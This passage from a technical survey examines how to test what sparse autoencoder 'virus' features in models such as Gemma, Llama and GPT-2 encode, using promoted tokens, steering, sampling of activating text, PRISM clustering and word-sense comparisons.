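| Gemma-2-27B, 39384 | 22 | 131,072 | medical infection descriptions | unreadable | 2.61 / 2.92 | 0.024% |
| Gemma-2-27B, 53842 | 34 | 131,072 | infection contexts | "infection", "infected", "infección" | 5.81 / 0.75 | 0.332% |
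| Gemma-3-27B-IT, 120694 | 16 | 262,144 | malware and viruses | unreadable | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.003% |

Some token always ranks highest, even for a direction that has nothing to do with the output, so the scores need a baseline. The scores of the suppressed tokens can serve as a rough one because, as Bloom and Lin observe, these tokens are often uninterpretable. In Gemma-2-27B, the score of "infection" for feature 53842 is almost eight times the size of the largest negative score. For feature 124758, the largest positive and negative scores are nearly equal in size, as one would expect from noise. Scores can be compared only within a row, because their scales differ between models.

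The clearest mismatch is feature 13670 in Llama-3.1-8B. Its label is "references to malware-related activities and variations", but the four words it promotes most are "infection", "infect", "infections" and "infected". "Malware" comes fifth and "virus" eighth. The scores are small, and "virus" at 0.17 barely exceeds the noise yardstick of 0.16. Still, with a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, it is very unlikely that so many related words would reach the top ten by chance.

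This list would fit a concept of infection that covers both domains. It would also fit an ordinary malware feature, because people write that malware infects computers, and infection is the essential part of Cohen's definition of a computer virus.

GPT-2 small gives some reason to prefer the second explanation. Its layer-7 dictionary has one feature labeled as malware (5209) and another labeled as disease (22574), and both promote "infection", "infect" and "outbreak". A malware feature can evidently promote these words even when the dictionary has a separate feature for disease. The malware feature in layer 1 (16092) shares eight of its top ten tokens with 5209, including the unexplained name "Mehran". That much overlap between distant layers suggests that the list of promoted words mostly reflects which words GPT-2 places near "malware" in its vocabulary. A feature that only detected the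 word "malware" could have much the same list.

Feature 14857 in Gemma-2-9B has a label about computer viruses, but it also promotes the medical word "antiviral". This is weak evidence of a medical sense, because "antiviral" ranks only ninth among the promoted words and resembles "antivirus" so closely that anything that promotes one would probably promote the other. "Vaccine" or "fever" would be stronger evidence, but neither is in the top ten.

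The label of feature 2720, in layer 1 of the same model, may be wrong in a different way. The label is "terms related to viruses and viral infections", but the promoted tokens are "Vir", "VIR", "Virgin" and "virtu", which share the letters "vir" but not a meaning. Promoted tokens in the first layers often match the inputs, so the feature may respond to spelling, perhaps to the letters "vir" in any word. A quick test would be to check whether it activates on "Virginia" and "virtual".

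Gemma-2-27B has two virus features in layer 10. Three language models wrote labels of differing breadth for one of them, feature 87283. One label is "viruses", which could include computer viruses. Another is about viruses or viral entities, and the third adds that the contexts are scientific or medical. The promoted words are unreadable, so they cannot be used to tell which label is right. The other feature, 124758, has labels about computer viruses and antivirus software, which makes the narrowest label for 87283 somewhat more plausible. If computer viruses have their own feature, 87283 may cover only biological ones. However, such a pair can also arise when a wide dictionary splits one broad concept into several features.

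Depth explains some of the unreadable lists, but not all. In Gemma-2-27B, the infection feature in layer 22 still has an unreadable list, while the one in layer 34 promotes "infection" in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. But feature 4788, in layer 7 of the smaller Gemma-2-2B, has a clear list that includes "virus", "infection" and "coronavirus", according to Neuronpedia. Features in late layers can also have unclear lists. Feature 62956, in layer 31 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, has two labels on Neuronpedia, one about viruses and programming functions and one about scientific paper references. Its top tokens are fragments of Romanian, Russian and other languages, which match neither label.

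Newer dictionaries do not necessarily help. Feature 120694 comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which provides interpretability tools for the whole Gemma 3 family. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* describes the collection's autoencoders, which cover every layer of models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The feature's label, "malware and viruses", is ambiguous, because "viruses" next to "malware" might mean only computer viruses. Its promoted tokens include "leting", "K" and the Chinese word for a loan.

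An investigator who finds a feature unreadable could try the Jacobian lens, a recent method that corrects for changes in representation between layers. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* provides fitted versions for 36 models. The method may work better on some models than others, and *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2.

### Promoted words are predictions

The words a feature promotes are guesses about the next token, so they may not resemble the text that activates it. "Bytes" is the top word promoted by GPT-2's feature 5209, probably because it completes "Malwarebytes", the name of a security company. Gemma-2-9B's feature 8776 promotes "Persky", which completes "Kaspersky", the name of another security company. Similarly, a feature that promotes "virus" could be active on the word "computer", before the text mentions a virus.

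Judging a feature by the words it promotes can be misleading. Bloom and Lin tested which GPT-2 features promote common boys' names, and feature 2896 scored highly. But when they looked at the text that activates it, they found that it often responded to punctuation after a male pronoun such as "he" or "his", and it did not seem to be a feature for names.

Investigators could learn more from the lists by looking beyond the top ten words. Anyone with the model's weights can look up the score of any token, including words that belong to only one domain, such as "hospital", "fever" and "vaccine" for medicine and "ransomware", "firewall" and "trojan" for computing. Bloom and Lin describe a method for testing sets of such words, token set enrichment analysis, which they borrowed from systems biology. The investigator chooses a set of tokens in advance, ranks the whole vocabulary by a feature's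 scores, and calculates whether the set is concentrated near one end of the ranking.

The sets should exclude words that belong to both domains, such as "infect", "virus" and "outbreak", because they would raise the scores of both a medical set and a computing set. Bloom and Lin met the same problem with a feature that seemed to promote both past-tense verbs and past participles. Many English verbs have the same form for both, so telling the two apart would have required verbs whose forms differ, such as "began" and "begun".

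Even a careful enrichment test would not show which inputs activate a feature. The stored records for the thirteen features in the table have no example passages, only the notice "No Known Activations". This notice conflicts with the densities. Feature 13670, for instance, has a density of 0.135%, and its record lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. If the density comes from those prompts, the feature was active on about 4,200 tokens. Passages that activate it must therefore exist, but an investigator would have to run the model to find them.

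In GPT-2's layer 7, the disease feature is active about nine times as often as the malware feature on the same corpus. The Llama feature is active nearly as often as GPT-2's disease feature and seven times as often as its malware feature. This weakly suggests that the Llama feature responds to more than malware, but the difference could also come from the corpus or the autoencoder.

### Descriptions based on a feature's effects

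Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied how much promoted words add to a feature's description. They had a language model write descriptions from three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate the feature most, its promoted and suppressed words, and the changes in the model's output when the feature is amplified. To measure those changes, they ran 32 random prompts through the model with the feature clamped at a high value and averaged the change in each token's logit. Because this method includes the responses of later layers, it might give readable words for features like 87283, whose weights alone don't yield any.

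Each description was tested in two ways. In the input test, a second language model read only the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five gave a higher average activation than the other five. The output test used three sets of text, one generated while steering the model with the feature and the other two while steering it with two different random features. A judge had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

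Descriptions based on activating passages usually did better on the input test, and those based on effects did better on the output test, often by large margins, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. But the output test was fairly noisy, and the method based on promoted words performed worse in early layers.

One of their examples, a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance but promotes words about war, may explain the Llama feature. The example feature seems to predict the language of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". Feature 13670 could work the same way, activating on text about computers and promoting infection vocabulary. Its label and its promoted words would then both be correct. None of the five hypotheses about what a virus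 feature encodes quite describes this case, because they are mainly about what activates a feature.

Such disagreements are common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the promoted words expressed a broader concept than the activating text, and for another 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. All 100 features had descriptions that passed both tests, so disagreements could well be more common among features in general.

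Promoted words can also help an investigator find the missing inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma-2-2B that Neuronpedia classified as "dead" because no text in its sample had activated them. They generated prompts from the words that each feature promoted or suppressed. They found at least one activating prompt for 62% of the features in the residual stream, the running activation vector that passes from layer to layer, and for 9.1% of those in the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start marker and one word. The same procedure would suggest sentences to try on a virus feature, but an investigator who tried only infection words might miss other kinds of text that activate it.

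### Steering and ablation

Steering and ablation test how changing the feature's activation affects the model's output. In steering, the investigator raises the activation while the model writes. In ablation, the investigator sets it to zero and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting ordinary text. The next table lists the predicted rather than measured results of both methods, which differ across the five hypotheses.

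| Hypothesis | Steering from a neutral prompt | Steering from a prompt about banks | Ablation worsens predictions on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word form | "virus" and similar spellings | "virus" appears in text about banks | text with the word "virus", in either sense |
| Self-spreading infection | infection in either domain | failures spread from lender to lender | malware and disease, with or without the word "virus" |
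| Two unrelated concepts | malware, disease or a mixture | the text turns to malware or disease | malware and disease |
| One domain (disease) | disease | the text turns to disease | disease, and malware only slightly |
| Threats in general | many kinds of danger | fraud, robbery or collapse | poison and violence as well as both kinds of virus |

The prompt about banks is the most useful because separating the infection hypothesis from the two-concepts hypothesis requires a third domain. Ablation also requires passages from outside computing and medicine, such as a description of a bank run.

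A feature can fail to steer the model even when its label is right. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly affect what the model writes. To measure this effect on output, they amplified a feature on the prompt "In my experience," and checked whether its promoted words became more likely. They sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Scores were mostly near zero in the first half of the layers and rose substantially in the last third. About 60% of all the features scored below a very low threshold of 0.01.

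One of the features in the study responded strongly to the word "primary". Steering with it had no obvious effect at low and medium strengths. At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". If Gemma-2-9B's feature 2720 works like this, steering with it might make the model finish words that begin with "Vir", which would be weak evidence about whether the feature encodes the concept of a virus. Feature 14857, in layer 35 of the same model, is a better candidate for steering.

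Late features can also be difficult to steer with. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how strongly researchers had to amplify features to get an effect. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the features in layer 20 needed more than the strongest setting tested, compared with 46% in layer 36. An investigator should therefore try a range of strengths before concluding that a virus feature has no effect. These results do not contradict Arad and colleagues, who measured whether a feature raises its own promoted words under one fixed, strong intervention.

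Successful steering is also limited evidence of which feature the model normally uses. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features highly similar to the direction for a target behaviour tend to steer about equally well. If amplifying a feature makes the model write about epidemics, amplifying neighbouring features might do the same, and the model might normally rely on one of those instead.

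Ablation tests that reliance more directly because it removes the feature on text where the feature is naturally active. A drop in performance on both malware and disease text would show that the feature matters in both domains. A small drop is harder to interpret. Tuomi (2026) notes in *Contrastive Projection* that other parts of a model can compensate for an altered component, which hides its effect. Similar features could also take over part of the ablated feature's role.

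### Literal and metaphorical uses of a word

Tuomi's study also addresses how a model represents the difference between literal and metaphorical uses of a word, which can't be determined from any single feature. The difference matters for "virus" because its computing sense began as a metaphor. If models had a general feature for figurative language, it might be active on computer viruses for reasons unrelated to infection.

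Tuomi applies the logit lens to the difference between two prompts' activations. He runs both prompts through a model, subtracts one activation vector from the other and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. The subtraction cancels whatever the prompts have in common. For "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", the single vectors give words like "not" and "more", but the difference gives "delicious" and "flavor" at one end of the ranking and "grooming" and "breeds" at the other.

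For the metaphor test he wrote a literal and a metaphorical prompt for each of the adjectives "cold", "sharp", "bright" and "heavy". The literal prompt for "cold" describes ice in a bucket and ends with "The temperature was", while the metaphorical one describes a reception at a party and ends with "The atmosphere was". In layer 24 of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the literal uses all gave physical words. The metaphorical uses gave words from different domains: emotion for "cold" and "heavy" ("tense", "gloomy"), tone of voice for "sharp" ("sarcastic") and intelligence for "bright" ("gifted").

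Tuomi then added these directions to other prompts. When he added the direction for "cold" to a prompt about a heavy mood, the model continued with "below zero". If the model had a single switch between literal and figurative language, the direction should have moved the prompt towards physical weight. The direction for "sharp" made the model continue with "sharp". Tuomi concludes that the model has no general feature for figurative language in these cases, and that each metaphor has its own mapping from one domain to another. The directions for "cold" and "heavy" were fairly similar, with a cosine of 0.58 (1 would mean the same direction). "Bright" had a cosine of 0.14 or less with each of the others.

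The injection results are good evidence against a single switch, but the evidence for metaphor mappings is weaker. The "cold" prompts end with "temperature" and "atmosphere", which already name the two domains, so the difference could come from these nouns and not from the two uses of "cold". The similarity between "cold" and "heavy" might have the same cause, since their metaphorical prompts end with "atmosphere" and "mood". Tuomi intended the prompts to predict different next words, and he limits his claim to four words in one model. He also chose the most illustrative cases from several hundred readings.

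He also found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the difference between "hot dog" and "cold dog" at the word "dog" gave no clear food word. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, identified the first as food and the second as an animal with near certainty. A model can therefore distinguish two meanings clearly even when the output words are unreadable. The same may be true of the two virus features recorded on Neuronpedia for layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B.

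He also compared five copies of a small model that differed only in their random starting weights. For the same contrasts, the top ten words had an average overlap of just 0.08, where 1 means identical lists. But when he scored words chosen to represent each concept, the direction gave the right ones higher scores than their opposites in all 20 combinations of model and contrast. So it matters little that "toxin" is on GPT-2's disease list but not on Llama's malware list. Scores for a fixed set of medical and computing words would be a better way to compare models.

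To apply the method to "virus", an investigator could subtract a sentence about a laptop with a broken screen from one about a laptop with a worm, and a sentence about a patient with a broken leg from one about a patient with influenza. If the model has a shared concept of infection, the two differences should point in similar directions. The prompts should leave out "virus" and "infected" and end with the same neutral words, so that shared vocabulary cannot produce the similarity. This design is better than subtracting a sentence about a virus on a laptop from one about a virus in a patient, which would show how the two senses differ but cancel any concept of infection they share.

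## Sampling and grouping the text that activates the feature

To find out which text activates a virus feature, an investigator runs the model on a corpus and records the feature's activation on each token. This usually gives far more activating passages than anyone could read. Investigators commonly read only the few with the highest activations, a method that *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls MaxAct. The survey describes the method as reasonable because a sparse feature should respond to only one pattern or concept. But the investigator doesn't yet know whether this holds for the virus feature.

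### Why the strongest examples can mislead

Suppose a feature activates on 1,000 medical passages and 1,000 computing passages. Its activations average 8 on the medical passages and 5 on the computing passages, and in each domain they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The twenty strongest activations will be above about 10, a level that fewer than one in a million computing passages would reach. All twenty passages will therefore be medical, although half the passages that activate the feature are about computers.

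Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found a similar separation in neurons. They ran language models on texts already sorted by topic, and a neuron's activations on each topic roughly followed a bell curve. For the neurons most strongly linked to a topic, the curves for different topics often overlapped little. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, neuron 1525 responded mainly to science and technology news. Articles near the middle of its range were about microprocessors, while those near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi. Articles near the lower end included sport and world news. Someone who read only the articles near the upper end could have concluded that the neuron responded to telecoms companies.

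Haider and colleagues show only three articles per range, so the individual articles provide little evidence. SAE features are at zero on most text, so their activations may not form the same bell curves. A difference in activation strength also doesn't prove that a feature encodes two concepts. A feature for the single concept of infection might activate more strongly on influenza than on malware because influenza is a more typical case.

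In image classifiers, the activation range that researchers examine greatly affects how many units look polysemantic. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) cites an earlier finding that 31% of neurons respond to unrelated concepts in their highest range. In a manual inspection of 128 units across all ranges, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts. Some of the increase could be noise, because weak activations are harder to interpret, but the other 15% of units responded to related concepts at every strength.

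### The interpretability illusion

The examples that activate a feature most strongly also depend on the corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes how misleading this can be in BERT, an early language model from Google. A single neuron's activations can appear to encode one simple concept when they encode something far more complex.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same effect for linear combinations of activations, so looking at directions instead of neurons does not remove the problem. They attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's representations and to the narrowness of common corpora, which cover only a small part of the sentences that English allows. A theme found in one corpus may therefore be only part of what a neuron responds to. The geometry could matter because sentences on similar subjects tend to lie close together, so the sentences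 farthest along a direction may be neighbours that share a subject even if the direction represents something else.

More recent work found that the choice of corpus still matters for SAE features. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 2026) tested labels for features of two models on four corpora: the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and code from GitHub. They scored how well each label matched its feature's activity, then calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. They count a share below 0.5 as poor. Across corpora, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, depending on the model and the type of score.

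On one type of score, the ten best features in the Pile and the ten best in C4 overlapped less than chance would predict. Both corpora consist of general web text, so domain-specific features don't explain the difference, as they might explain a lower score on GitHub than on Wikipedia. Scores from different random draws of a single corpus also agreed poorly, with no agreement value above 0.35. The labels stayed similar in wording even when their scores varied, so getting nearly the same label from two samples is not strong evidence that the label is right. These results concern the scores and do not show that the features themselves are unstable.

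A published set of examples can also omit an important token. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature for which Neuronpedia's stored examples did not include "endforeach", a programming keyword. When researchers placed candidate tokens in six short templates, "endforeach" activated the feature most strongly overall. The token may well occur in the underlying corpus. An investigator could try "ransomware" and "influenza" in similar templates to test a virus feature before searching a large corpus.

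### A sampling procedure

A better sample has to cover weak activations as well as strong ones, and both domains in more than one corpus. The investigator can obtain one as follows:

1. Choose at least two corpora with different proportions of medical and computing text, and set part of each aside for testing labels later.
2. Sort the passages by domain before looking at the activations. The categories should be medicine, computing, both and neither, since a report about ransomware in a hospital belongs to both. Record whether each passage contains the word "virus".
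3. Run the model and record the highest activation in each passage, including passages on which the feature is inactive.
4. Divide the nonzero activations into bands, with the same cut-offs for every corpus. Draw the same number of passages from each band in each domain, or take them all if there are too few.
5. For each domain, calculate how often the feature is active and how strong its activations are. Use the passages from neither domain as a baseline for noise.
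6. Repeat the draw to see whether the conclusions change.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar but simpler recipe. To write a label, it takes up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. To test the label, it uses separate articles and includes passages on which the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. Such passages are harder to tell from real examples than random text is. The recipe does not balance the sample by domain, which matters when one domain is rare.

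### An example with invented counts

In an example with invented numbers, a medical corpus and a computing corpus each contain 100,000 passages, 10,000 of them about viruses. In the medical corpus, 9,000 of those are about biological viruses and 1,000 are about computer viruses. In the computing corpus, the proportions are reversed. A feature with a maximum activation of 10 is active on 60% of the passages about biological viruses, 40% of those about computer viruses, and no other passages.

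| Activation | Medical corpus, biological | Medical corpus, computer | Computing corpus, biological | Computing corpus, computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 to 10 | 1,620 | 4 | 180 | 36 |
| 5 to 7.5 | 2,160 | 56 | 240 | 504 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 1,080 | 140 | 120 | 1,260 |
| Above 0 to 2.5 | 540 | 200 | 60 | 1,800 |
| All active passages | 5,400 | 400 | 600 | 3,600 |
| All virus passages | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

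Computer viruses account for 7% of the active passages in the medical corpus and 86% in the computing corpus, even though the feature behaves identically in both. The difference comes entirely from how many passages each corpus contains about each kind of virus. An investigator with only the medical corpus might call this a disease feature with some noise, and one with only the computing corpus might call it a malware feature. To avoid this error, the investigator should divide the number of active passages in each domain by the number searched in that domain, which gives activation rates of 60% and 40% for the two domains in either corpus.

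If each passage counts as the midpoint of its band, the average strength is 6.0 for biological viruses and 2.9 for computer viruses. The computing responses are weaker but too common to dismiss as noise, because the feature is never active on unrelated text and 15% of its computing activations are above half the maximum. This counts against the hypothesis that the feature is specific to medicine.

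Ten passages drawn at random from the strongest band of the medical corpus would have about a 2% chance of including one on computer viruses. Five passages from each of the four bands would include two on average, but would still have about a 10% chance of including none. Drawing separately from each domain removes this risk.

Even a good sample can fit several hypotheses. A word-form feature could produce these counts if medical passages contain the word "virus" more often than computing passages do. The investigator can check this by comparing medical and computing passages that contain the word, and then comparing those that don't. Sentence pairs written to differ in only one respect would give a more precise test.

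### Grouping the examples with PRISM

An investigator with hundreds of activating passages may want to group them automatically. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) introduces a method that gives each feature several labels instead of one. The paper uses "feature" for both neurons and SAE features.

PRISM starts with 512-token excerpts from C4 and averages the feature's activation over each one. It then selects 1,000 excerpts by taking one at each small step between the 99th and 100th percentiles of average activation. These cover a wider range of activation strengths than a short list of the strongest excerpts would.

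Next, a separate model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers called a sentence embedding, so that excerpts with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then sorts the excerpts into five clusters. It places five centres among the embeddings, assigns each excerpt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its excerpts' embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researcher chooses the number of clusters in advance, so the algorithm produces five even if all the excerpts are about the same thing.

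A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then reads the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation in each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and writes a label for what they have in common. To measure polysemanticity, PRISM embeds the five labels and averages the similarity of all ten pairs:

$$S = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{s}_j)$$

Here **s**ᵢ is the embedding of label *i*. Kopf and colleagues treat a feature with a low average as more polysemantic.

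They tested each label by having Gemini write ten texts to fit it, then comparing the feature's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 control texts. The score is the probability that a text written for the label activates the feature more than a control text does, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They tested about 60 features in each model.

| Model and component | PRISM, best of five labels | PRISM, average of five | Earlier single-label method |
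|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small, SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The earlier method is OpenAI's GPT-Explain for GPT-2 XL and the combined descriptions of Gur-Arieh and colleagues for the others. The comparison of 0.85 with 0.64 favors PRISM because it sets the best of five labels against a single label. One of the sanity checks shows how large this advantage is. When Kopf and colleagues gave each GPT-2 XL neuron labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of the five still scored 0.65, and when they wrote labels for clusters of random sentences, the best scored 0.68. Real labels clearly did better than either, so they capture something about the neurons. On average, though, a PRISM label was about as accurate as one from GPT-Explain.

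For SAE features, even the best labels were only slightly better than guessing. One possible reason is that PRISM ranks excerpts by their average activation over 512 tokens, which suits neurons better than sparse features. An excerpt where a feature has an activation of 10 on a single token averages 0.02, while one where it has an activation of 0.5 on 60 tokens averages 0.06. PRISM would therefore rank the second excerpt higher, even though the first contains a much stronger response. For a virus feature, it would be better to sample excerpts by their highest activation.

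The evidence for the polysemanticity measure is also mixed. In most models, a feature's own five labels were more similar to each other than labels taken at random from other features, but in Llama the two levels of similarity were often close. One of the paper's authors also labelled the clusters for six features and rated how polysemantic each feature was, and these ratings correlated well with the automatic measure.

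Kopf and colleagues' main example is feature 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, a neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. Kopf and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to multiple distinct concepts. But a neuron that detected only the words "a" and "an" might get all three labels, since these words occur in "a dozen", "an hour" and "a wonderful holiday". The labels may therefore describe different contexts in which a single pattern appears.

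### How PRISM could misjudge a virus feature

The same problem would affect a feature for infection in general. Sentence embeddings reflect the subject of a whole excerpt, so k-means would put hospital reports and security bulletins in separate clusters. Their labels might be "transmission of respiratory viruses" and "removal of malware from computers", which are not very similar even though both describe infections. A feature that combined two unrelated concepts could be active on the same excerpts and get the same labels. PRISM defines a concept as a cluster of inputs, so it cannot identify a concept that spans several clusters.

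Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three clusters are medical and two are about computing, and that labels have a similarity of 0.8 within a domain and 0.4 across domains. Four of the ten pairs of labels are within a domain and six are across domains, so the average similarity is 0.56. The average would be the same whether or not the feature encoded a single concept.

PRISM can also make the opposite mistake, because it samples only the top percentile. Suppose it ranked passages by the activations in the table of invented counts. In the medical corpus, the top 1,000 passages would all come from the strongest band, which contains only four passages about computer viruses. All five labels would probably be medical, and an average similarity of 0.8 would make the feature look monosemantic. In the computing corpus, the top 1,000 would contain about 420 biological passages and 580 computing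 ones. The labels would then cover both domains, their average similarity would fall, and the feature would look more polysemantic only because the corpus had changed. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts their method finds depend on the corpus and that it may miss rare ones.

Sampling lower percentiles would help but could add noise. When Kopf and colleagues used the weakest quarter of activations in GPT-2 XL, the best labels scored 0.69, about the same as labels for random sentences. With the strongest quarter, they scored 0.85, the same as with the top 1%. The weakest quarter is less of a problem for SAE features if the investigator first removes the zeros. PRISM is then useful for discovering which domains a feature responds to, including unexpected ones, but not for deciding whether a single concept connects them.

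### Texts that should activate the feature but don't

Activating examples don't show how often a feature is inactive on similar text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test for this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected the ten short passages that activated it most strongly and five other activating passages, chosen with a preference for higher activations. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini and asked for ten new texts that shared the passages' common traits and were equally varied. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

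Tian and colleagues left the feature's label out of the prompt because, in early trials, adding an automatically written label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. This apparently happened because some labels were too general. For a virus feature, a label like "viruses" could lead a model to write about kinds of virus that never activated the feature.

They applied the test to a dictionary of about one million features for Gemma-2-2B. Most features did well, but some with apparently good labels did not. Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human judges confirmed that poor texts were mostly not the cause. They rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of other real examples.

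Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with about one million. Tian and colleagues kept only features that had at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens and stayed active on at least 90% of their shortened examples. In the widest dictionaries, this removed 79% of the features they considered. Rare features and features that need a long context might behave differently.

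High sensitivity would not by itself show that a virus feature covers both domains. If all 15 examples were medical, the new texts would be medical too, and a feature active on every one of them might still be inactive on text about malware. The investigator should therefore run the test separately with medical and computing examples, drawn from all the activation bands. If no computing text activates the feature, the investigator has to write the computing texts from the proposed concept instead of from examples.

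If the feature is inactive on one of those texts, that is weak evidence that its concept excludes computing. A feature for infection in general with a sensitivity of 0.5 would be inactive on half of them. If its failures were independent, it would be inactive on ten in a row only about once in a thousand times, but they may have a common cause.

A generated text may fail to activate the feature because it has too little context. In about 30% of the texts that Tian and colleagues generated, no more than five tokens came before the word that was supposed to activate the feature, and failures were more common when there was little text before that word. The investigator can avoid this by adding a sentence or two of context before the description of the malware.

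Feature absorption is harder to deal with, because rewriting the texts will not help if a narrower malware feature is active in place of the infection feature. Checking which other features are active on the texts where the infection feature is inactive would show whether there is a candidate malware feature. Finding one would not prove absorption, because a dictionary with a purely medical virus feature could also have a malware feature. But it would be a good reason not to conclude from the infection feature's inactivity alone that the model's concept of infection is limited to biology.

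## Testing the feature with controlled pairs of words and meanings

Corpus passages differ in many ways at once, so even a good sample of them cannot show whether a virus feature responds to the word, the meaning or the subject. An investigator can separate these by writing sentences that differ in only one of them. Two studies have made such controlled comparisons for hundreds of ambiguous words. Their methods also apply to "virus", but the investigator must test some additional words to determine what the feature encodes.

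### Crossing words with meanings

Ait Hou and Hwa sorted pairs of sentences by whether the target words were the same and whether their meanings were the same. This gives four kinds of pair, illustrated here with "bank".

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (lender) | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| Different word | "bank" (lender) and a synonym | "bank" (lender) and an unrelated word |

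They took their sentences from SemCor, a collection of 1960s text in which human annotators marked the sense of each word. They chose 407 nouns and verbs that had two clearly different senses, with about ten sentences for each sense. SemCor contained usable synonyms for 251 of these words.

Ait Hou and Hwa recorded the activations of a model's feed-forward neurons at the target word in each sentence, then measured how similar the activations were between the two sentences in each pair. If the neurons mainly represented meaning, the activations should have been more similar for pairs with the same meaning but different words than for pairs with the same word but different meanings. The opposite was true in all nine models they tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

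They summarise this result as the lexical contribution ratio:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{word only}} - M_{\text{meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

Each *M* is the average similarity for pairs that share the word, the meaning, both or neither. A positive ratio means that sharing a word raises the similarity more than sharing a meaning does. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only the word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only the meaning, and the ratio was 0.45.

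For LLaMA-2-70B, a ratio of 45% implies that word form accounts for about 73% of the effect, not 45%, and meaning accounts for the other 27%. This assumes that sharing a word adds an amount *F* to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds an amount *S*, and sharing both adds *F* + *S*. The ratio *R* is then (*F* − *S*)/(*F* + *S*), and the share due to the word is (1 + *R*)/2. Both effects are small in absolute terms, because the figures imply a difference of only about 0.09 between sharing both and sharing neither.

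The ratio generally falls in deeper layers. In GPT-2, it goes from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the share due to the word falls from about 87% to 65%.

Part of the effect may come from missing context. Seven of the nine models process text from left to right. When such a model reaches "bank" in "The bank was steep and muddy", it has only "The" as context, so its activations cannot yet reflect the right sense. The same can happen in SemCor's natural sentences, where the words that settle the meaning can come after the target. Ait Hou and Hwa found that the ratio fell more steeply in BERT and ELECTRA, which process the whole sentence at once, as one would expect if missing context were part of the explanation.

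### Sense-selective and sense-blind features

The lexical contribution ratio describes a whole layer, so it cannot classify a single feature. For individual neurons and features, Ait Hou and Hwa use the sense selectivity index:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

μ_A and μ_B are the average activations on sentences with each sense of a word, and σ_pooled is the standard deviation within the two groups. A neuron counts as sense-selective if its index is above 2, and as sense-blind if its index is below 0.5 and its activation is above the median.

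The index is Cohen's d, a standard statistic. Ait Hou and Hwa describe their thresholds as the usual ones for large and small effects, but the conventional thresholds are lower. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies them as 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. The strict threshold of 2 helps explain why fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons were sense-selective in any layer. Lowering it to 1.5 roughly doubled the number.

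With ten sentences per sense, the index also has a standard error of about 0.45, so a neuron with a true index of 0.8 would appear sense-blind about a quarter of the time.

Ait Hou and Hwa then applied the index to two published dictionaries for GPT-2, one four times as wide as the other. They counted a feature as active for a word if it responded to more than 30% of the sentences for either sense, and as sense-blind if it was active for both senses and had an index below 0.5. The table shows the share of active features that were sense-blind.

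| Layer | 32,000 features | 128,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
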